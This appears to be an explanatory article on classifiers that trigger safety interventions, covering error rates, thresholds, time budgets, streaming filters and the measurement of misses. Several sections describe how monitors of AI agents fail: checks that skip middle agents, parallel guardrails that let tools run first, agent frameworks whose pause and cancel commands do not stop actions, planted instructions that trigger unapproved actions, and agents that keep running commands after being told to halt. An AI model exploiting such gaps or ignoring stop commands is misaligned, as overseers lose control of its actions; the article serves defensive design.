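# Errors and delay in learned classifiers that trigger safety interventions

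## How a classifier comes to trigger an intervention

Some safety systems use a trained classifier to decide when to intervene. While the system runs, the classifier turns data about the system's behavior into a score. When the score passes a set threshold, it immediately sets off an intervention, such as braking a car, removing a post from a platform or blocking a coding agent's command. The classifier and the rule that turns its score into action together make up a trigger. Triggers miss real dangers, raise false alarms and sometimes fire too late, and their error rates drift as conditions move away from the data engineers used to set the triggers.

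Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts traditionally wrote down the properties a system must keep, and a monitor checked them during operation. This works well when sensors can measure the relevant state, such as speed or distance, but badly for software that finds a runway in a camera image. Nobody can write rules that describe what a misread runway looks like, and there is no easy way to double-check the image without a neural network. Engineers therefore train the monitor on data too.

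Such checks learn to flag different things. Dario and colleagues distinguish conditions the designers did not plan for, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the particular model makes errors. These categories overlap only partly, since a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. A detector may therefore be excellent at recognizing unfamiliar images but mediocre at finding danger.

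### From behavior to outcome

The behavior might be, for example, a robot arm swinging toward a person under the control of a learned policy. Cameras and joint sensors record some of this movement, and the classifier receives part of the recording as its input. The classifier uses the input to compute a score, which should rise with the danger. A rule compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. The alarm starts the intervention. In the robot experiments of *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), the intervention is a protective stop, in which the motion command goes to zero and brakes lock the joints. The outcome may be that the arm stops before it reaches the person, or that it stops a moment after hitting them.

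*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes runtime verification, where a program's monitor passively receives events and flags violations, from runtime enforcement, where the monitor counters incorrect behavior before it happens. A dashboard of danger scores is a form of verification, so its designers can judge it by whether its flags are correct. A classifier that triggers an intervention is part of enforcement, so it must also flag the behavior early enough for the intervention to prevent it.

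*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, recommends that designers write down, for every monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. Test reports for classifiers usually omit the deadline, but an alarm that comes too late for safe intervention is, for safety purposes, a miss.

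### Four outcomes and five rates

Each decision of a trigger ends in one of four ways. A dangerous case raises an alarm (a hit) or fails to (a miss). A harmless case raises an alarm (a false alarm) or passes without one. Five rates describe the results, and most confusion about them comes from the denominators:

- The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that raise no alarm. Statisticians call it the false-negative rate, and it equals one minus recall.
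- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, before any classifier looks at them.
- Coverage is the share of dangerous cases that reach the classifier at all.

A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm in 1% of safe cases. If dangers are rare enough, nearly all of its alarms can be false.

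Coverage is the easiest of the five to forget, because a test set normally contains only cases that somebody gave the classifier. Gaps in coverage can arise from where a system runs its checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of software agents, warns that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. A harmful step by an agent in the middle can therefore go unchecked, however good the classifiers are. The guide recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

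### Moving the threshold

The threshold sets how many misses the operator accepts in exchange for fewer false alarms. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives 20 scored cases, few enough to check by hand. The ten positive cases, which for a trigger are the dangerous ones, score 0.98, 0.93, 0.87, 0.84, 0.73, 0.67, 0.57, 0.43, 0.34 and 0.18. The ten harmless ones score 0.79, 0.62, 0.54, 0.48, 0.37, 0.28, 0.24, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.03. Flach works out the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.5, and results at other thresholds can be calculated from the same scores.

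| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 70% | 59% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, plots the share of dangerous cases caught (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. With the cases sorted from highest score to lowest, the curve starts at the bottom left corner and goes one step up for each dangerous case and one step right for each harmless one. For Flach's cases, it climbs four steps before first turning right, at the harmless case with a score of 0.79. Perfect scores would take the curve straight up to the top left corner and then across, while uninformative scores give, on average, the diagonal.

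Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along this staircase-shaped curve. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a different curve, and therefore a better classifier or better input. The area under the curve is a common summary of it, and equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the 20 cases, the area is 0.80. It is useful for comparing classifiers, but it averages over all thresholds, and a trigger uses only one.

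The precision column needs more care than the other two because half of Flach's cases are dangerous, which is rarely true in deployment. If only one case in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier kept the rates it has at a threshold of 0.65, the ROC curve would look the same. But every 10,000 cases would produce 0.6 hits on average and about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

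### Gates and monitors

A trigger can work as a gate, which holds an action until the classifier has judged it, or as a monitor, which runs while the action proceeds. Much of the literature calls both "runtime monitors". Software engineers call the two approaches synchronous and asynchronous monitoring. Cassar and Francalanza (2015), in *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems*, distinguish them by whether the program pauses at each event until the monitor acknowledges it or continues while the event waits in a buffer.

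A gate makes every action wait for the classifier, including the great majority that are harmless, but no flagged action has begun when the classifier flags it. A monitor does not delay harmless actions, though a dangerous one is already under way when the alarm comes. Cassar and Francalanza measured the overhead on a web server and found it substantially lower for the asynchronous arrangement. They also built a hybrid that pauses the program only at events that need a timely response, and its overhead was close to that of the asynchronous arrangement.

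Chatbot filters offer the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each piece of an answer until the filter has scanned it. The alternative mode sends pieces to the user immediately and blocks later ones once the filter finds a problem, by which time the user may have read the offending part. Running the check in parallel is riskier for agents that act. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation of its agent toolkit, input checks run in parallel with the model by default, and the model may already have used tools when a check finds a problem. Developers can switch to a blocking check, which adds latency.

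If the classifier behind a gate hangs, the whole system stops, whereas if a monitor hangs, the system keeps running without protection, possibly without anyone noticing. A designer can set a time limit on how long the gate waits, but must then decide what happens when the limit expires. OpenAI recommends that the gate fail closed for sensitive cybersecurity actions, so that an action without a verdict does not run.

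Gates suit separate actions that can be delayed, such as a payment or a shell command, but not the control of a fast-moving car. Even where a gate is possible, it protects only against harm that is recognizable in the single action it checks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and then writes to someone outside the company. Policy permits each step alone but forbids the sequence, so a gate that judges each step separately lets both through.

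### What an alarm can set off

Interventions differ in what they cost when the alarm is false and in how much anyone can take back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents build a graduated series, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination, and that those who deploy them choose thresholds in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. The *Five-Plane* architecture adds milder options such as narrowing an agent's permissions or deferring an action until a missing check is complete. A rough ordering, from cheap to expensive, looks like this:

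| Intervention | How to take it back | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system down or narrow its permissions | Lift the limit | Some lost speed or function |
| Refuse a single action | Allow it, or let the system find another way | A retry |
| Pause and ask a person | Resume from the saved state | Waiting time and the person's attention |
| Stop a machine | Restart it | The current task, sometimes new danger |
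| Isolate or terminate | Start again | All the work in progress |

Which interventions are most disruptive depends on the situation. Refusal disrupts little in the coding agent that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another route. Refusing a payment that has to arrive today would be much more disruptive. The effort involved in handing over to a person varies just as much. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks human interventions by mental effort, with a short command such as "slow down" near the low end, far below interventions that require the person to plan and to adjust the plan as results come in.

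Rollback is missing from the table because it repairs an effect that has already occurred. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats it separately from the responses to a proposed action, since undoing an action is not a stricter form of refusing it. Rollback is also limited because each step needs an inverse, and some actions, such as sending an email, have none. Saving the system's state before every risky step takes storage and time, and when several agents have changed the same records, reversing one agent's changes can disturb the others. Under the *Five-Plane* architecture, designers therefore classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and the last kind requires explicit authorization. This classification indicates for which actions a late alarm still has some value.

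The best threshold depends on which intervention the classifier triggers. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for signs of failure in the step-by-step records of software agents. At a threshold of 0.957, it caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms on the test records. That setting suits an automatic reset, which would discard good work if triggered wrongly. At 0.750, the monitor caught 85.2% of failures with a precision of 86.4%, which is good enough for alerting a human operator.

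### Counting the harm that remains

The whole chain fits into one line of accounting:

harm remaining = harm without the trigger × (1 − coverage × share detected in time × share of interventions that work) + harm and cost of false alarms

Each share counts only the cases that got through the previous step, so the share detected in time is out of the dangerous cases that reached the classifier, and the share of interventions that work is out of the cases detected in time. The shares can therefore be multiplied even if the steps do not fail independently. If some harms are worse than others, one weights the cases by severity.

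Suppose a system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Coverage is 0.9, the trigger detects 0.8 of the covered harmful actions in time, and 0.9 of the resulting interventions work. Together these prevent 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 of the harms, so about 35 remain. Ten of those never reached the classifier, 18 reached it but raised no alarm or a late one, and about seven raised a timely alarm but the intervention failed. With a flawless and prompt classifier, 19 harms would still remain, made up of the ten that never reached it and nine in which the intervention failed. That is about two more failed interventions than before, because more timely alarms lead to more interventions that can fail.

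If the same 90% of harmless actions reach the classifier, it checks roughly 900,000 of them. A false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic reports for its coding agent on real internal traffic, then produces about 3,600 false alarms, compared with 72 timely correct ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on the intervention. If each false alarm only makes the agent retry, hardly anyone will notice. If each takes a minute of a person's time, they will take 60 hours in total, and the person will learn that about 49 in 50 alarms are false.

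The identity extends a simpler one from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines a monitor's safety gain as the hazard it removes and its residual hazard as the hazard that remains, so the two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. It defines availability cost as the useful work lost because of the monitor. Suppose every error of the underlying model is equally harmful and every alarm raised on an error prevents its harm. Then safety gain and residual hazard, divided by the share of wrong predictions, equal recall and miss rate, and availability cost, divided by the share of right predictions, equals the false-alarm rate. Under those assumptions, a classifier's test scores would be enough to judge it as a monitor.

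Guerin and colleagues checked how far the assumptions hold with a simulated car whose pedestrian detector they disturbed with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults over 53 runs. Scored as a classifier, the monitor looked good: it flagged about three quarters of the detector's errors, with a false-alarm rate of about 9%. Scored by what happened on the road, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's running time by 80%. The second number has a simple cause. An alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, and a run had 220 frames, so a modest error rate per frame left few runs intact. (The simulated car also stopped instantly, which flatters any braking system.)

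The share of interventions that work also depends on both the alarm and the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of failure alarms for robots, found that how useful an alarm was depended on the response it triggered. In the study's two main test conditions, no monitor did demonstrably better than never intervening.

False alarms can also do harm directly, so the last term of the identity includes more than lost time. Guerin and colleagues' other example is a drone that must make an emergency landing in a city, with a monitor that rejects unsafe landing sites. If the monitor wrongly rejects a good site and there is no other, the drone cuts its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. In some of these cases the safety gain was negative, meaning the drone would have landed more safely without the monitor.

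## Working out how much time the trigger has

A trigger's time budget runs from the start of the dangerous behavior to the last moment the intervention still works. Designers can usually estimate it before they train the classifier, and they should, because it limits how long the classifier can take to detect the behavior.

Five delays have to fit into the budget:

- Sensing takes time because sensors sample the world at intervals. With ten camera frames a second, a danger can go unrecorded for up to 0.1 seconds.
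- Computing the score takes a few milliseconds for a small classifier and much longer for a large language model.
- Waiting for confirmation adds delay when the trigger needs several high scores in a row, so that one bad frame does not set it off.
- Transmitting the alarm takes time whenever the classifier and the intervention run on different machines.
- The intervention itself takes time to work, as brake pressure builds up or a program reaches a point where it can stop.

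The first three make up the detection delay. Adding the worst plausible values is safer than adding the averages, since a trigger that is fast on average can still be late when an intervention is needed.

A safety check can also run less often than the sensor takes readings. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, describes policies that plan a whole sequence of movements from a single observation. If a safety check runs only when such a policy replans, it has to wait until the sequence ends.

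### A braking example

A car is traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when an obstacle appears 25 m ahead. Its brakes slow it by 7 m/s². For speed v, distance d and deceleration a, braking takes v²/2a, or 13.8 m. That leaves 11.2 m to cover at full speed, so

time budget = d/v − v/2a = 1.80 − 0.99 = 0.81 seconds.

With a total delay of 0.8 seconds, the car stops about 10 cm short of the obstacle. With a delay of 1.3 seconds, the brakes engage only 6.9 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 35 km/h with half of its kinetic energy left. With a delay of 1.8 seconds, the car reaches the obstacle without braking at all.

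Both delays could easily occur in the same car. Suppose sensing takes 0.1 seconds, computing the score 0.1, transmission 0.05 and the build-up of brake pressure 0.25. If the trigger needs four high-scoring frames in a row at ten frames a second, confirmation adds 0.3 seconds and the total is 0.8. Nine frames instead of four would bring it to 1.3. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a deliberate one-second wait in its software.)

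The budget also varies sharply with speed and road surface. At 60 km/h it is 0.31 seconds, and at 70 km/h no trigger is fast enough, because braking alone takes 27 m. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the budget at 50 km/h is 0.41 seconds. At 40 km/h on a dry road it is 1.46 seconds, so even the slower trigger would stop the car in time. Driving more slowly can therefore gain as much time as using a faster classifier. Few systems have such a simple formula. For a robot handling objects, engineers may have to find the point of no return, or recoverability horizon, by experiment.

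Staged interventions ease the conflict between acting quickly and being certain. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022), a simulated emergency-braking system first warns the driver, then brakes partially at two levels, and brakes fully only when the obstacle is close. A false warning does little harm, so the system can give it early.

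Gautham and colleagues also showed that a monitor's position affects how much time it has. They flooded the car's internal network with extra messages, which delayed the distance and speed readings sent to the braking controller. One monitor checked the gaps between network packets, and another checked whether the car was slowing down when it should. Both detected the problem, but the network monitor detected it much earlier.

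### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car engineers have standard names for these intervals. They come from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, whose first part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), sets out the vocabulary. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to the hazardous event it could cause if no safety mechanism steps in. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains how the standard divides the response. The detection time covers noticing the fault and confirming it, and the reaction time covers reaching a safe state. Together they must be shorter than the fault-tolerant interval:

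detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The same arithmetic works for a learned system that does something dangerous without any component having failed, as long as time is measured from the start of the dangerous behavior. The fault-tolerant interval ends at the accident, which is 1.8 seconds in the braking example. The time budget is only 0.81 seconds, because it ends at the last moment when the intervention can still prevent the accident.

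The inequality can give the wrong answer when an intervention slows the danger down while it acts. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the car comes to rest 2.8 seconds after the obstacle appears, one second after it would have hit the obstacle without braking. If the safe state is standstill, the system fails the inequality even though the car stops before reaching the obstacle. Calculating the car's path, as above, avoids this error.

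When a safety function is spread over many components, each one uses up part of the available time. Moving the work to one central computer shortens the path, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* points out, but creates a single point of failure.

Reaction can easily take longer than detection. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested a program that supervises a self-driving vehicle and counted any detection slower than 0.5 seconds as a miss. In two of the tests, the vehicle took 1.07 and 1.25 seconds after detection to stop completely. When detection met the limit, even an instantaneous detector could have saved at most half a second. In the tests, detection also took longer when an anomaly grew into a hazard gradually, and in such cases it is hard to say when to start timing.

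### Choosing between latency and lateness

Software designers can often avoid the deadline by using a gate, which cannot be late because the action waits for it. A gate's delay is limited only by how long users will wait. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents in commercial use, sets the limit as a fixed fraction of the application's own response time, giving a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. The filter meets this target partly by answering with one token, allow or block, so nearly all of its time goes into reading the input. About 93% of that input is the same preamble every time, so the system stores the processed version and reuses it.

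The remaining 10% of calls may take longer. In a gate, these slow calls delay the reply. In a monitor with a deadline of 100 milliseconds, any slow call about a dangerous action would be a miss, even if its score were accurate. A monitor therefore needs a latency target for its slowest calls.

### Screening an answer while the user reads it

When a chatbot displays its answer while a filter is still checking it, the filter's delay determines how much unchecked text the user sees. At 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a half-second delay exposes 40 tokens.

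A short buffer removes much of this problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, let the model keep writing while a classifier checks the previous sentence, and show the user only sentences that have passed. The filter is thus a gate for the user and a monitor for the model. They compared three arrangements in a simulation, using answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks and a classifier that took 36 milliseconds per check:

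| Arrangement | Added time per answer | What the user can see before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the whole answer | 36 ms | Everything, unless the application holds the answer back |
| Model pauses for a check after each chunk | 576 ms | Nothing unchecked |
| Model continues while a buffer holds the text | 36 ms | Nothing unchecked |

The buffer works this well only while the classifier keeps up. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished a chunk faster than the classifier could check one, and the added time rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

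Checking every token is also practical if the classifier reuses the internal computations of the model it guards. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built this way, which checks each token before release and adds 2.33 milliseconds per token. With the filter, an answer of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor that stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in their data average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, enough for a substantial part of a set of instructions. Yu and colleagues report figures between 5% and 27%, depending on the test set, and say that 90.5% of unsafe answers were caught within two sentences.

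These figures count from the beginning of the answer, but the harm may begin later, so they are not detection delays. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring delay, using 813 unsafe answers annotated with the sentence where the harm begins. The largest monitor in the paper raised the alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%. An alarm can therefore count as on time even after the user has read a whole unsafe sentence. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful halfway through.

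### What early decisions cost in accuracy

A classifier trained on complete answers does badly on unfinished ones. When Li and colleagues applied a 7-billion-parameter classifier of this kind repeatedly as each answer grew, its false-alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 36.8%, while its miss rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. It judged fragments as if they were complete, and every new token gave it another chance to raise a false alarm. They also trained a monitor of the same size with labels for individual tokens, which had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 2.8%.

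Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the training labels. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern. When they labeled every token of a harmful answer as harmful, including the harmless opening words, their filter made 137 false alarms and 10 misses on one test set. With labels that rose gradually, following the filter's own estimate of where the risk began, it made 38 false alarms and 31 misses. The gradual labels more than halved the total number of errors but roughly tripled the misses.

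Some of the trade-off remains even with good labels. Li and colleagues let operators choose how many harmful tokens the monitor must find before it stops an answer. Raising this number increased precision from about 84% to 98%, but the miss rate also rose from about 1% to 9%, and users saw more of the harmful text.

Kavumba and colleagues tried to gain time by forecasting. They sampled 16 continuations of each partial answer, scored their harmfulness with another classifier, and trained their monitor to predict the average score. The monitor can then raise an alarm before anything explicitly harmful appears. Training on the worst continuation instead of the average raised the share of timely alarms from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones from 4.5% to 6.8%.

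### Whether a stop command stops anything

For agents that use tools, the last delay in the budget is the easiest to underestimate. An agent framework, the software that runs an agent's steps, may report that it has paused or cancelled a run while an action is still under way. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether pause, cancel and timeout commands hold in six widely used open-source frameworks. Each test was a minimal program that needed no language model and logged exactly when an action took effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation.

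| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Tool running at cancellation | Tool running at timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Ran | Took effect anyway | Took effect anyway |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Ran | Took effect anyway | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Ran | Took effect anyway | Took effect anyway |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Ran | Took effect anyway | Stopped, or setup refused |
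| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Took effect anyway | Took effect; caller had to wait |
| LangGraph.js | Ran | Took effect anyway | Took effect anyway |

In the most serious failure, an action runs while a person is still deciding whether to approve another action from the same step. For example, an agent may plan a refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer about it. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email, and rejecting the refund cannot recall it. A faster reviewer would not help, because the second action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 363 that depended on the approval did. Developers can therefore avoid this failure by making sensitive actions explicitly wait for the approval.

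Whether cancellation worked depended on how the tool ran. The Python results in the table are for tools running on a separate worker thread. Tools written so that Python can interrupt them stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to make the pattern possible, GPT-4o combined an action needing approval with another tool call in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%, and one DeepSeek model never did in 975 runs. When live models drove the unmodified software, actions ran without approval in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model produced the pattern. But on a more natural benchmark of customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not arise. An attacker who plants instructions in the agent's input can reliably cause the problem.

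Khan's remedy is to make every action pass through a separate gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the measured violations and added about a millisecond per write, but it protects only against actions that go through it.

Even a working cancel command may not stop everything at once. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the guide to another framework, describes options to cancel immediately, after the current model call, or after all current tool calls. Waiting for the tool calls avoids half-finished work but takes as long as the slowest tool. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) adds that a stop must prevent new model calls, withdraw open approval requests and reach any helper agents. In the software it examined, one stop test failed once in ten runs, and nobody could find the cause.

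A trigger that only tells the model to stop also depends on the model's cooperation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures this by counting the commands an agent runs after being told to halt.

### A time-budget worksheet

The worksheet below contains the braking example and a column for another system. Entries should be worst-case values under the hardest conditions the system must work in. For an agent, the intervention has taken effect when no further action can execute, which may be well after the screen shows "cancelled". If the margin is negative, the designer can shorten a delay, start with a milder intervention earlier, slow the system down, or replace the monitor with a gate.

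| Entry | Braking car | Your system |
|---|---|---|
| Event that starts the clock | Obstacle appears 25 m ahead | |
| Last moment at which the intervention still works | Brakes must bite 11.2 m later | |
| A. Time budget between the two | 0.81 s | |
| B. Sensing | 0.10 s | |
| C. Computing the score | 0.10 s | |
| D. Waiting for confirmation | 0.30 s | |
| E. Transmitting the alarm | 0.05 s | |
| F. Intervention taking effect | 0.25 s | |
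| Margin: A − (B + C + D + E + F) | 0.01 s | |
| Harm if the trigger is 0.5 s slower | Impact at about 35 km/h | |
| Condition that shrinks the budget most | Higher speed: none left at 70 km/h | |

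## Measuring misses and false alarms

The time budget determines which alarms come early enough to count. To calculate error rates from these alarms, an evaluator must first define a single case.

### Choosing the unit

If an agent takes 100 actions in a session and false alarms are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action produces at least one false alarm in 33% of harmless sessions. Misses, however, are less frequent per session than per action when a dangerous session contains several dangerous actions. If it contains four and the trigger misses half of such actions, the trigger still catches 94% of these sessions, assuming that the misses are independent and that the actions missed before the catch do no lasting harm.

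In practice errors cluster, so it helps to report them in several units, such as per hour and per patient. *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* does this for a seizure detector. The detector caught 21 of 24 seizures, and on average 60% of its alarms were correct. It raised 0.087 false alarms an hour, or about two a day, but seven of the ten patients without seizures had none, while another patient had 99 in 93 hours.

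Counting events also requires a rule for matching alarms to dangers. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Progress-Residual Fusion for Anticipating Navigation Retreat in Robotic Flexible Endoscopy*, trained a model to predict when the operator of a robotic endoscope would pull back. When they counted an alarm as correct only if it came in the last half second before a retreat, the model caught 15.9% of retreats, with 2.78 false alarms a minute. When they extended the window to a full second, the same alarms caught 54.0% of retreats, with 0.97 false alarms a minute.

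Other matching rules are lenient about when an alarm occurs. *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection* counts a seizure as detected if an alarm overlaps any part of it, even its last second. In *PROVIA* (2026), which looks for mistakes in videos of people following a procedure, every recall figure fell when an alarm could count only toward the mistake in its own time slot.

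*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting error rates per step for debugging and per episode for release decisions, because harm usually occurs at the level of the whole episode. For most triggers, it is useful to report the share of dangerous episodes missed, which tracks harm, and the number of false alarms per hour or session, which tracks disruption.

### Finding enough dangerous cases

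False alarms are fairly easy to measure because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. Measuring misses requires dangerous cases, which are harder to get, and each source of them has a weakness.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | Misses on dangers that actually occur | Few cases, and only those somebody noticed |
| Staged cases, with the real system in an arranged situation | How the system's own dangerous behavior looks to the trigger | The designer's choice of situations determines how often danger occurs |
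| Synthetic cases, written by people or models | Rare dangers in quantity, with a known starting point | Often cleaner than real cases, and sometimes easier |

The measured miss rate can depend heavily on whether the test cases are real or synthetic. The classifier that Anthropic tested missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks, although the two sets also contain different kinds of danger, which may explain some of the difference.

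In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) gave an agent 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment that contained sensitive files, and recorded 357 runs. By their labels, every run of the communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% of the code-debugging runs. These figures apply to the tasks they wrote and are weak evidence of how often agents leak data at work.

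Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) used synthetic cases in *StepShield* because companies will not release their logs, and real incidents are too rare for statistics and have no harmless version for comparison. They collected 127 incident patterns and had language models write pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, but one goes wrong at a known step.

Testing a trigger on pairs of dangerous and harmless runs shows whether it reacts to the topic instead of the danger. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) matched 327 dangerous runs with harmless runs of the same task. A small language model without special training flagged 91% of the dangerous runs, but in 55% of the pairs it flagged both runs.

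### Disputed labels

Some of a trigger's apparent errors are errors in the labels. *Automated detection of spreading depolarizations in electrocorticography* describes a detector for waves of electrical disruption in the brain. The experts who labeled the recordings had deliberately left out doubtful events. An expert who reviewed 323 supposed false alarms judged that 126 were definitely real events, 50 probably and 48 possibly.

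A second review like this should also cover cases without an alarm, including misses, because re-examining only the false alarms can raise the trigger's score but never lower it. Reviewers should not know whether the trigger raised an alarm.

Annotators can also disagree about when the danger began. In *StepShield*, their agreement on the starting step was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but if the time budget is only one or two steps, a one-step disagreement can turn a hit into a miss.

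Measured error rates can mislead when the labels and the trigger use similar rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor caught 36 of 38 violating runs, far more than the language models they compared it with. But the monitor tracks risk using largely the same rules that produced the labels, so the result partly measures how well it predicts its own rules. The rules are also based on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent, so an email with all personal details removed could count as a leak.

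### Verification bias

Reviewers normally look at alarms, because alarms land on somebody's desk. If nobody checks the cases without an alarm, the misses stay invisible.

*Adaptive Remote Sensing Paradigm for Real-Time Alerting of Convulsive Epileptic Seizures* describes a camera system that monitored for seizures for 230 days. Of its 189 alarms, 132 were for real seizures, a precision of 70% (which the paper calls specificity). To save storage, the researchers kept only the video fragments that contained alarms, so nobody can count the seizures that the system missed.

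Medical statisticians call the distortion "verification bias", because patients who get the definitive examination have usually tested positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, five of whom have the disease. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed five of 55 cases, or 9%. But scaling up the biopsy results in each group gives about 50 cases among all 400 patients with normal scans and about 67 among the 100 with abnormal ones, so the miss rate is about 43%.

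This correction works if the decision to examine someone depended only on recorded facts, such as the scan result. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) distinguishes this from selection that depends on the disease itself, which is harder to correct. User complaints similarly depend on the harm itself, because people complain when it has become visible. Random sampling avoids this problem because the evaluator decides which cases to examine.

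### Sampling the traffic that raised no alarm

The basic method, which Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out in detail, is to review every alarm and a random sample of everything else. If reviewers find c dangerous cases among m sampled from N without an alarm, then

estimated misses = c × N/m

estimated miss rate = estimated misses / (hits + estimated misses).

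Because misses are rare, it often pays to divide the unflagged cases into groups by score and sample the riskier groups more heavily. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose 100,000 actions reach a classifier and reviewers can look at 1,500 that raised no alarm:

| Group | Actions | Reviewed | Dangerous | Each stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 500 | 500 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
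| No alarm, score just below threshold | 1,500 | 500 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| No alarm, medium score | 8,000 | 500 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| No alarm, low score | 90,000 | 500 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 46 out of 136, or 34%. Without the weights, it would be 11 out of 101, or 11%. The false-alarm rate is 410 out of about 99,900 harmless actions, or 0.4%.

If there really were 46 misses, a simple random sample of 1,500 would contain none of them about half the time, and the estimated miss rate would be zero. The estimate would be 42% with one miss in the sample and 60% with two.

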